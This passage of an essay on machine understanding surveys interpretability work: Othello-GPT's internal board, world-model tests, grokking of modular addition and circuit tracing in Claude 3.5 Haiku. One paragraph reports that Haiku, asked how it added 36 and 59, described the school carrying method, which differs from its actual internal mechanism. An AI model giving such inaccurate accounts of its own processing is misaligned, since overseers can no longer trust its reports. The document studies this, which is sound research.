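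Only the Jordan pathway links Jordan to basketball, so only that pathway is evidence of state-of-the-world understanding. The general pathway would contribute just as much if the sentence were about a footballer. Tracing the activations can show how much each pathway contributed to the answer "basketball", which the answer alone doesn't show.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

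In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on the game of Othello to find out whether a network can track something that changes. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The disc on a square can therefore change colour without anyone playing there again.

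The network had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are filled at the start). It learned to predict the next move only from lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", without the rules or a picture of the board. Its starting weights contained no information about which squares were neighbours. One version learned from about 140,000 games between human players, and another from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random.

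The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first only 0.01% of the time on new games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The version trained on human games had an error rate of 5.17%. Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise them all, but Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation by removing from the training data every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The network's error rate was still only 0.02% on a test that included such games. Some boards in those games could also arise from other openings, but the sequences of moves were new.

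Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Linear probes, which look for a single direction per state, were wrong at least 20% of the time. A non-linear probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. A better baseline is the error rate of probes on an untrained network, which was about 26%. The non-linear probe's low error rate therefore depends on something the network learned in training.

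To check that the network uses what the probe reads, Li and colleagues also adjusted the network's activations until the probe read one square differently, for example black instead of white. They then let the network continue from the same list of moves. This edit gave the board a different set of legal moves. If the edited board had eight legal moves, the researchers compared them with the network's eight most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Scored against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in 17 cases. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

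Li has compared the network to a crow that listens through a window while two friends call out their Othello moves. After many games the crow starts calling out legal moves, and the friends find seeds on its perch laid out like their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. The comparison is good, but it makes the network's board seem more stable than it is. The researchers had to repeat their edit in several layers because the next layer partly restored the original board. The network has no single stored board, so in a closer analogy the crow would keep rebuilding the old arrangement from the moves it remembers.

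Li and colleagues also measured how much each square contributed to a prediction by editing the squares one at a time. In the network trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal were almost the only ones that mattered. In the network trained on human games, distant squares mattered too. Beckmann and Queloz see this as a sign that the network grasps the board as a connected whole, as expert players do. They may be right, but the probes for this network were less accurate, with error rates of at least 9.4%, so the edits may have changed more than the intended square.

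### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to read the wrong property, rather than because the network stored the board nonlinearly, as their failure had suggested. They trained new linear probes to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy on the same network rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

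Black and white take turns under the same rules, so a network can use one procedure for every move if it encodes discs as "mine" and "yours". The direction for "mine" then indicates a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's. No single direction indicates "black" throughout the game, so a linear probe that looks for one will fail.

A probe can succeed for the wrong reason, as with the truth probes. The Othello case shows that a probe can also fail because the researchers chose categories that seemed natural to them but that the network doesn't use.

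Nanda and colleagues also found a much simpler way to edit the model's representation of the board. They added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at a square, without the repeated adjustments that Li and colleagues had made. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc by adding the direction for "empty" left 0.02 errors. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, later rebuilt the linear probes and also reported nearly perfect edits.

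The linear directions also helped explain parts of the computation. Attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares have been played, after which a probe can tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Some of these heads look only at the current player's moves and others only at the opponent's. The network also represents which discs have just changed colour. Subtracting the direction for a flipped disc moved the network's predictions towards a board on which the disc hadn't flipped. This reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, though the edit worked less cleanly than the others.

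The network can't follow a whole game as a person would, using the flipped discs to update the previous board after each move, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers. It has to work out the current board from the list of moves in far fewer steps, though its internal board does change with every move.

### Larger models trained on the same game

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to models with about seven billion parameters, such as Mistral-7B. When trained on the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models produced two moves in a row, error rates rose to about 3% to 6%, and models trained only on human games were wrong at least a fifth of the time. Models already trained on ordinary language often learned the game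 more slowly.

To avoid the weaknesses of probes, Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another. They looked for a linear transformation that would map one model's activations to another's for the same moves, then measured how well the two sets matched. The similarity scores ranged from 69% to 97%. They conclude that models of quite different designs learn similar internal representations of the board, and Beckmann and Queloz cite the result as an extension of the Othello findings to larger models.

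The result is weaker than it looks. The models Yuan and Søgaard compared had learned from only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time on random games. Networks that have similar activations but make so many illegal moves may share something other than an accurate board, such as information about which moves tend to occur together. Yuan and Søgaard also present their findings as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's argument that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. But matching two networks' activations doesn't connect either of them to a board. The edits to the smaller network are better evidence of that connection.

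### The jet-stream objection

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still deny that the network represents the board. Beckmann and Queloz, who credit an anonymous reviewer with this version of the objection, compare the network to a climate model. Jet streams, the fast winds high in the atmosphere, appear in the model's simulated weather although no variable in the program stands for a jet stream. Someone who knows what to look for can find them in the numbers, but we wouldn't say that the model understands jet streams. Likewise, the network might not represent the Othello board even though researchers can extract it from the activations.

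Beckmann and Queloz have three replies. One is that linear probes can read the board. Othello-GPT arranges this information in a simple way that fits the logic of the game, when it could have used a form that only a complicated probe could recover. This reply answers the suspicion that the probe reconstructs the board by itself, but it is less effective against the comparison with jet streams. A climate model stores wind speeds at many points, and the average wind in a band of the upper atmosphere is a weighted sum of those speeds, so a linear probe could probably find a jet stream too.

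Beckmann and Queloz also appeal to geometry. Each square has its own probe directions, and Li and colleagues found that these directions, reduced to three dimensions, form a pattern that resembles the board. Beckmann and Queloz repeated the analysis with the linear probes in two dimensions and found a clearer grid, in which neighbouring squares lie next to each other. An ordinary program needn't store neighbouring squares near each other, so the network could have done without this arrangement.

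Li and colleagues didn't check whether the network uses the grid. They also found a jumbled version of it when they trained probes on a network with random weights, so the probing method may produce some of the pattern. One possible source is that neighbouring squares tend to be in related states, whatever the network does. Yuan and Søgaard found that the models' starting representations of moves also cluster by position, so a network may encode the layout in several ways. Beckmann and Queloz conclude only that some correspondence with the board exists. On Williams's structural account, that correspondence would count as representation only if the network also exploits it.

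The strongest reply is causal. Editing the internal board changes the network's moves, which wouldn't happen if the board were a by-product that played no part in the predictions. Yet changing the winds in a simulated jet stream would also change the weather that the climate model predicts, which suggests that the comparison doesn't support the sceptic's conclusion. A climate model does represent the jet stream's winds in the sense that matters here, though it sounds absurd to say that it *understands* them. The edits are good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board, but whether representing it in this way amounts to understanding it depends on what "grasping" a connection requires.

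### Local rules and shortcuts in the same network

Lin and colleagues later studied how the network computes the board. Their interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), describes many independent rules that are less tidy than the rules of Othello and each apply to a small part of the board. One rule updates particular squares only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. They couldn't rule out that the network had also learned one compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it relied on the collection of rules.

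Relying on a collection of local rules may be less of a failure than it sounds, because a perceptron layer has no simple way to write a rule once and reuse it for every square, as a person does with the rule about trapped discs. A reader of the report questioned whether local rules take fewer of a network's resources than the full conditions for a legal move, repeated for each square. Either way, rules that produce an accurate board are evidence about how the network works out the board. They count against a general understanding of flipping, which would belong to the third tier, more than against the claim that the network keeps track of the position.

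Other shortcuts do not use the state of the board. Beckmann and Queloz report that Lin and colleagues found neurons that track how far the game has gone and favour moves common at that stage, such as moves to the edge late in the game. A network that relied only on these neurons would often choose a legal move without representing where any disc was.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of this. If the network worked out its moves from the board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the thirtieth move on, the order was sometimes reversed, increasingly often as the game continued. The probes also became less accurate towards the end. One explanation is that few empty squares remain and most are legal moves, so a simple rule about which squares are empty and what surrounds them might be enough to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues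 couldn't tell whether the network computes the board less accurately because it has a shortcut, or learned a shortcut because it has difficulty computing the board.

Even so, editing the board in the second half of the game changed the moves as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. In the opening, where few positions are possible, it may have memorised some of them. So even for this small network, the claim that it represents the board is more accurate for some stages of the game than for others.

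### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Probes mostly test one square at a time, so high average accuracy can hide how often a board has at least one error. If a probe is right about each square 99.6% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time. In practice the errors cluster towards the end of the game, so the share of perfect boards is probably higher, but many boards could still contain an error.

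Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) designed tests for this kind of problem. They assume that the true world is a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Two sequences that lead to the same state should allow exactly the same continuations. For example, if two orders of play produce the same Othello position with the same player to move, every sequence of moves that is legal after one is legal after the other. Two sequences that lead to different states should differ in at least one continuation. A model that has learned the states should meet both conditions, but a model that has learned only which tokens are likely to come next may violate them.

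Vafa and colleagues trained models on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always proposed a legal turn, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions contained impossible streets, and the models did much worse when forced to take detours. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) concludes that probes can wrongly suggest that a model's internal representation of the world is sound.

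In a 2025 follow-up to their work on maps, Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict the orbits of planets, which it did well. They then adapted it to related tasks, such as predicting the force on a planet, and its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. It seemed to have learned shortcuts that worked for the orbits, though someone looking only at its predicted paths might have thought it had learned the law.

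Training data seems to affect how good a world model is. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) mentions another finding from the 2024 work: artificial training data, for instance random walks, can give a model a more accurate picture of its world than real data does. This may be because taxi drivers keep to sensible routes, so their journeys rarely show what happens on other routes. Othello-GPT fits this pattern, since the version trained on random games made fewer illegal moves and had a more accurate internal board. But that version was also trained on more than a hundred times as many games. Yuan and Søgaard trained models on the same number of games, 20,000 of either random or human play, and tested each group on its own type of game. The models trained on human games made fewer illegal moves.

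A language model gives some probability to every token, so tests of this kind require the tester to choose a cut-off above which a continuation counts as one the model accepts. A different cut-off can change the verdict. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* avoids this choice by using adversarial sequences, which testers select to lead a model into an error.

Vafa and colleagues' results are compatible with the experiments on Othello-GPT. A network's internal board can affect its moves and still contain mistakes, just as a person can find the way home using a mental map that puts some streets in the wrong place. But editing a single square can't show how many mistakes the board has or whether they appear only in unusual situations, and both matter because Beckmann and Queloz require state-of-the-world understanding to fit the actual world.

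These tests are harder to apply to ordinary language. Othello has 64 squares with three possible states each, nothing is hidden, and every change follows from a move in the list. Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to the fruit flies that biologists study, and warn against drawing conclusions from it about how well a model can track an open-ended world. Belinda Li and colleagues came somewhat closer to ordinary language in 2021, when they adapted two language models to artificial tasks in simple English and found that the activations carried at least weak information about the situation the text described. Researchers could extend the taxi test to stories, for example by having a key end up in the same drawer by different routes in two stories and checking whether a model treats the endings alike. But no rules determine which continuations of a story are allowed, so the researchers would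 have to decide which differences count as mistakes.

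## General algorithms found inside networks

Othello-GPT tracks its board at least partly through many local rules, so it is a doubtful example of a network with one general method. Researchers have found clearer examples in copying and arithmetic, where they can write down a method, predict what it would produce and compare the prediction with what the network does.

The simplest example is the induction circuit, the pair of attention heads that completes a repeated name such as "Zorba Quint". The heads must be in different layers because the second searches for information that the first has already added to each position. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that such heads drive much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text it is given.

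Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is a network that adds modulo 113. Unlike the induction circuit, which can only copy, this network computes answers that appear nowhere in its input.

### Addition on a clock face with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained this network on about 3,800 (30%) of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Nothing in the input indicates that 56 comes after 55.

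The network learned to place the numbers on circles. On the simplest circle, each number sits at its own hour of a clock face with 113 hours. To add 71 to 55, the hand starts at 55 and moves on 71 hours, which takes it past the top of the clock to 13. The network doesn't have to work out 126 and subtract 113, because going round the circle has the same effect. In numerical terms, it stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, where x and y are the angles of the two numbers:

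cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network then has to score all 113 candidate answers. It uses several circles, each with its own frequency k, and on a circle of frequency k the hand moves k hours for every step from one number to the next. The score of a candidate c is roughly

score(c) = Σ α cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where a and b are the two numbers, the sum runs over about five frequencies, and each frequency has its own weight α. In the network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely, the frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

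For 55 + 71, the right answer, 13, makes a + b − c equal to 126 − 13 = 113, a full turn of the clock, so the cosine is 1 at every frequency. The wrong answer 12 makes it 114. At k = 1 the cosine for 12 is 0.998, so a network that used only this frequency would barely separate 12 from 13. At k = 41 the number 13 is at hour 81 and the number 12 is at hour 40, more than a third of a turn apart, and the cosine for 12 drops to about −0.65.

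One fast clock isn't enough either. At k = 41, the neighbours of 13 on the clock face are 2 and 24, and these now score 0.998. Because 113 is a prime number, every frequency from 1 to 112 puts the same numbers round the clock in a different order, and each order leaves 13 with two close neighbours. The neighbours differ from one frequency to the next, so adding several frequencies together removes the near ties. The cosines for four candidates are:

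| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 24 | −0.65 | −0.83 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.3 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

If the five frequencies have equal weight, the closest rivals to 13 are 29 and 110, and both score far lower. This gap matters because a network turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities. To make 13 a hundred times as probable as its nearest rival, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its cosines by about 3,000, while a network with these five would need a multiplier of only about 2. Large multipliers require large weights, which the training penalised.

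### From memorised sums to a method

"Grokking" is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has mastered its training examples. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. Nanda and colleagues trained a network that soon got every training sum right but kept getting most other sums wrong. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training sums.

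Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could look back at earlier stages of training and measure how far the network already relied on it. In one test, they removed the five frequencies from the network's scores and checked whether it still got the training sums right. Memorised answers are spread thinly over all the frequencies, so a network that relies on memory should hardly notice. In another test they kept only the five frequencies and discarded everything else. The results divide the training into three phases:

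1. **Memorising** (up to epoch 1,400). The network learns the training sums, and it doesn't yet use the five frequencies.
2. **Circuit formation** (epochs 1,400 to 9,400). Accuracy hardly changes on either the training sums or the new ones. However, removing the five frequencies does more and more damage, so the network is switching to the trigonometric method on sums it could already do. Its weights shrink as this happens.
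3. **Clean-up** (epochs 9,400 to 14,000). The penalty on large weights removes what is left of the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums suddenly rises.

The network therefore had the method well before its test results improved, and a tester who looked only at its answers would have seen no progress for about 8,000 epochs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from the memorised solution, whose noise badly hampers the general one until the two are about equally strong.

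Grokking depends on training conditions. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never grokked without a penalty on large weights or some other form of regularisation. With enough training data, performance on training sums and new sums improved together, with no delay.

### How ablation confirmed the formula

A formula can fit a network's behaviour without describing how the network works, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by removing or replacing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the formula's five frequencies from the network's output scores sharply raised the prediction error, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only those five reduced the error by 70%, which suggests that the rest of the scores was mostly noise.

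They ran similar tests inside the perceptron layer. When they replaced the activations of 433 of its 512 neurons with values calculated from short trigonometric formulas, the error rose by only 3%. The layer passes its result on along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers erased only these directions, the error rose above that of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

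The formula also accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million scores (113 for each of the 12,769 sums), using only five adjustable weights. Few claims about the inside of a neural network have such thorough support. Nanda and colleagues warn that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that the network learned only one small task.

### The same method in other small networks

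Later studies have found closely related methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, a type of network that generates pictures, to do modular addition with images of numbers. The model also grokked and combined periodic features through trigonometric identities. The frequencies vary between networks, and the transformers that Nanda and colleagues analysed used between three and eight. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms.

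*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that networks that have learned modular multiplication do it by adding exponents on a clock. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one well-chosen number, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. These networks had looked like an exception because they seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which the paper attributes to analysing multiplication with a tool designed for addition. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network's representations of them form a few clean circles again. Othello-GPT's mechanism also looked messy until researchers described the discs as "mine" and "yours".

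In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers, worked out its algorithm and copied its weights into a larger model. They then trained the larger model on questions that were 80% subtraction and 20% addition. It became accurate at both operations and used the copied circuits for both.

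### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Nobody designs a large language model to do arithmetic. It learns to add because sums occur in the text it has to predict. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "36+59=". They replaced its perceptron layers with a more readable stand-in, and found that separate paths estimate the size of the answer and work out its last digit:

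- **Rough size.** Features for numbers of about the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This in turn activates a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Final digits.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding two such numbers. This activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer. A third path produces an estimate of medium precision.

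The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is an entry in a table of one-digit sums, like the table children learn by heart. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. A neuron adds up its inputs and is active if the total is high enough. Suppose one neuron had to be active for every pair that sums to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for these two pairs add up to the same number as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four inputs are involved. If the first two totals are high enough to activate the neuron, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the neuron will also be active for a wrong sum. The model therefore has to detect particular pairs first and combine them in a later layer.

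The results of interventions on Haiku were mostly consistent with this account. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, the final-digit path collapsed while the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as expected if it were adding 9 to 9. But when they reversed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the exact digits.

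The best evidence that these features form a general procedure is that the model also uses them where no sum is written. Lindsey and colleagues found the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995 because the journal's volume numbers count up from 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9 but also feed a later step that leads to the correct answer, 27.

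When asked how it added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. This does not match the method it used internally. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

### Trigonometry or a collection of heuristics

Researchers disagree about whether large models add by one trigonometric algorithm or by many separate rules of thumb. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue for trigonometry. They tested three openly available models on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. In each model, the activations for numbers form a kind of helix. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, while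 others trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The position on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers gives the last digit. The steady coordinate is needed to distinguish 95 from 195, which fall on the same point of every circle.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with a different first number and replaced the activation for that number with the helix's value for the original one. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 when they copied in the real activation. They found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. Perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They propose that the perceptrons build this helix using the same identities as the small network that adds modulo 113.

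However, they could not isolate that middle step, and they say the original researchers couldn't isolate it in the small network either. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. They conclude that the trigonometric method may be only one of several that a model uses to solve the same addition problem. The helix was less useful for some other tasks, such as division and solving a simple equation.

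Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded instead that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" in particular neurons, not a single algorithm. According to Ameisen and colleagues, who say their own findings on Haiku broadly agree with that work, some neurons respond to properties of the two numbers and others to properties of the result, such as its rough size or its remainder after division.

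Both sides accept that models combine an estimate of size with information about remainders. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* similarly reports that perceptron layers mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly work out remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. A neuron that reads the circle of ten is active for every tenth number, and can be interpreted as either a rule of thumb for sums that end in 5 or a small part of a rotation.

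The disagreement is about how a model combines the two numbers. It might apply one rule to all pairs of final digits, as the trigonometric identities do, or have a separate entry for each pair. The tracing of Haiku supports separate entries. But Ameisen and colleagues think these entries may partly result from the design of the model and of their tool, which describes every computation with a small number of active features. Such a tool could show a smooth rotation as separate pieces. The studies also examined different models, which may have learned different methods. Either method is much more compact than storing 10,000 answers, since a table of 100 pairs of final digits and a rough estimate of the answer's size would cover them all.

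### Other circuits in a deployed model

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model first activates features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not do this, although the researchers also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step route.

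In another experiment, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the circuit was the same in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English sentence, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the right language each time. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". The circuit therefore seems to have separate parts for the operation, the word and the language, which the model can combine freely. One weakness of this evidence is that the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength.

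The model also chooses rhymes in advance. In 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line, and the model ended the next line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found planning features in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the method missed some features.

### How much of a model these circuits explain

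The circuits that researchers have traced cover a small part of what a large model does. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The largest stand-in they built for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest predictions.

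Some gaps come from the method, which takes the attention patterns as given. It can trace the information that moves between words but can't explain why the model moved it. In the experiment on opposites, it misses an important step that works by changing what the attention heads attend to. The method can also distort the computations it does trace. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy model with a known circuit, in which the same kind of stand-in turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations. There is only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models. If it does, it gives no reason to doubt the two-step route from Dallas to Austin, because the distortion hides intermediate steps and doesn't invent them. It would be more of a worry for Haiku's addition, where several short parallel paths might conceal a longer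 procedure.

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) say in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that most of this research consists of case studies that are hard to compare or generalise. They have set up a competition to test whether researchers can tell from a model's internal states if it solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem by a robust method. A model counts as robust on a problem if it still succeeds when the problem changes in ways that shouldn't matter. In their first trials, on an eight-billion-parameter model, a probe of its activations was right about 58% of the time and a classifier that used signs of the model's confidence about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

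## Whether running a general algorithm is grasping a principle

The network that adds modulo 113 has a general method, and the evidence for this is among the strongest in interpretability. A pocket calculator also has a general method, but hardly anyone thinks it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz say that the network's circuit "functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding", which means understanding why something is so. Epistemologists usually require that the connections a person relies on are true and bring many facts under one principle, and that the person can reason with them and is justified in relying on them. If a calculator also meets these conditions, either it understands addition or the conditions aren't sufficient for understanding.

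### Whether a calculator meets the same conditions

Someone could program a calculator to add modulo 113. Given 55 and 71, its chip would add them in binary, column by column, carrying where necessary, and get 126. Because 126 is larger than 112, it would then subtract 113 and display 13.

Both machines rely on truths, the network on trigonometric identities and the calculator on the rules of place value. If the connections also have to explain the answer, the calculator may do slightly better. A teacher asked why the answer is 13 would probably say that 55 and 71 make 126, which is 13 more than 113, rather than mention cosines.

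Both machines also unify many facts. The network's circuit handles 12,769 sums, and an eight-digit calculator handles about 10¹⁶ by reusing a few kinds of component. Beckmann and Queloz add that the circuit compresses a collection of memorised cases. The calculator doesn't do this, because it never memorised any sums.

They credit the network with the ability to reason because it correctly answers sums outside its training data. The calculator also correctly answers sums nobody has typed into it before. But this is only one of the abilities Hills lists in her account of understanding. Neither machine can explain its answer or work out what would change if the modulus were 59, and the network can only output a number from 0 to 112.

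As for justification, Beckmann and Queloz point out that the circuit has a wide scope, that the network uses it consistently, and that it reflects a pursuit of simplicity, because training penalized large weights. The calculator has a wider scope and is at least as consistent. Its engineers presumably wanted a simple design, just as Nanda and colleagues wanted small weights when they added the penalty, so in both cases the preference for simplicity came from people, not the machine.

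A supporter of the three-tier framework could accept that the calculator has a little understanding. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly allow that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of the conditions for mental representation to a small degree. But principled understanding is the highest tier, and on this view Blaise Pascal's mechanical adding machine reached it in the 1640s. Most people who ask whether language models understand are asking about something that Pascal's machine lacked.

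Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed superbly, but Grzankowski says people don't consider it intelligent. In his view, the classic examples of "dumb" AI lack flexibility or learning, and also lack sensitivity to what their symbols mean. The adding network learned its method, but it isn't flexible, and it is hard to see how it could be sensitive to meaning. It learned from patterns of symbols, and nothing in its training indicated that they stood for numbers. The same data could have described the positions of a cogwheel with 113 teeth.

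### What might set the network apart

The network learned its method, whereas engineers built the calculator's method into it. This matters if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that an internal state is about something only when a history of selection has given it the function of representing that thing. But it seems odd to make understanding depend on who found the method. Most people learned to add from a teacher, and they don't understand addition less than a child who worked it out alone.

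Quirke and colleagues put a small network's adding circuit into a larger model. If a system has to discover a method to understand it, the small network understood addition and the larger model didn't, although both ran the same circuit. A defender of this requirement could reply that the copied circuit keeps its history, since the researchers chose it because it added correctly. But engineers also keep a chip design because it adds correctly, so by this reasoning a calculator would understand addition too.

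Unlike a calculator, the network also replaced memorised answers with a method. This is an impressive feat of learning, but it doesn't seem necessary for understanding. Networks with enough training data learned the method without a long period of pure memorisation, and it would be strange if they understood addition less well for that reason. The change is better seen as evidence that the finished network has a general method.

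A third difference is that Claude 3.5 Haiku can detect that a situation calls for addition when nobody has written a sum, and it can use the total for something else. A calculator displays its result, and a person has to decide which numbers to add and what the total means.

This difference matters more than the other two, but it doesn't help Beckmann and Queloz with their main example. The network that adds modulo 113 does nothing with its answers beyond producing them, so by this standard it belongs with the calculator. Meeting the standard also isn't enough. An accountant might know when to add figures and what the total means, but always use a calculator and have forgotten how to add by hand. She understands what addition is for, but she may have little idea why the method works. A chatbot that sends its sums to a separate calculator program would be similar. A convincing case of principled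 understanding therefore seems to need both a general method and a system that can use it for many purposes. Haiku has some of each, though its method for final digits looks more like a table of one-digit sums than a single principle.

### Conforming to a rule and being guided by it

The calculator comparison assumes that researchers can tell which rule a machine follows. Any system that gives the right answers conforms to a rule, meaning that the rule correctly describes its behaviour. The planets conform to Kepler's laws in this sense without following them. A system follows a rule only if something inside it corresponds to the rule and helps produce its behaviour.

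The philosopher W. V. Quine used this distinction against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Many sets of rules can describe the same sentences. If speakers can't say which set they use, Quine asked, what makes it true that they follow one set and not another?

Gareth Evans imagined a language of ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, and another has learned the twenty words. They understand exactly the same sentences. But if the second speaker forgets one name, she loses ten sentences at once, while the first can lose any single sentence and keep the rest. Their understanding has different causes, and the pattern of losses reveals the difference.

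The philosopher Martin Davies developed this idea into an account of tacit knowledge in 1990. Budding, who applies it to language models, presents it as a middle position between conforming to a rule and storing the rule explicitly, as older AI systems did when they consulted a database of written statements. Davies sets three conditions:

1. The system's inputs and outputs mean something.
2. Wherever several inputs and outputs share a pattern, a single internal mechanism is responsible for all of them. He calls this mechanism a causal common factor.
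3. Inputs of the same kind share some physical property that brings this mechanism into action.

Suppose a network answers "Paris" to many differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. If it has memorised each question with its answer, changing one stored pair will affect only that question. If it has tacit knowledge of the tower's location, one mechanism produces all the answers, so changing it will affect them all.

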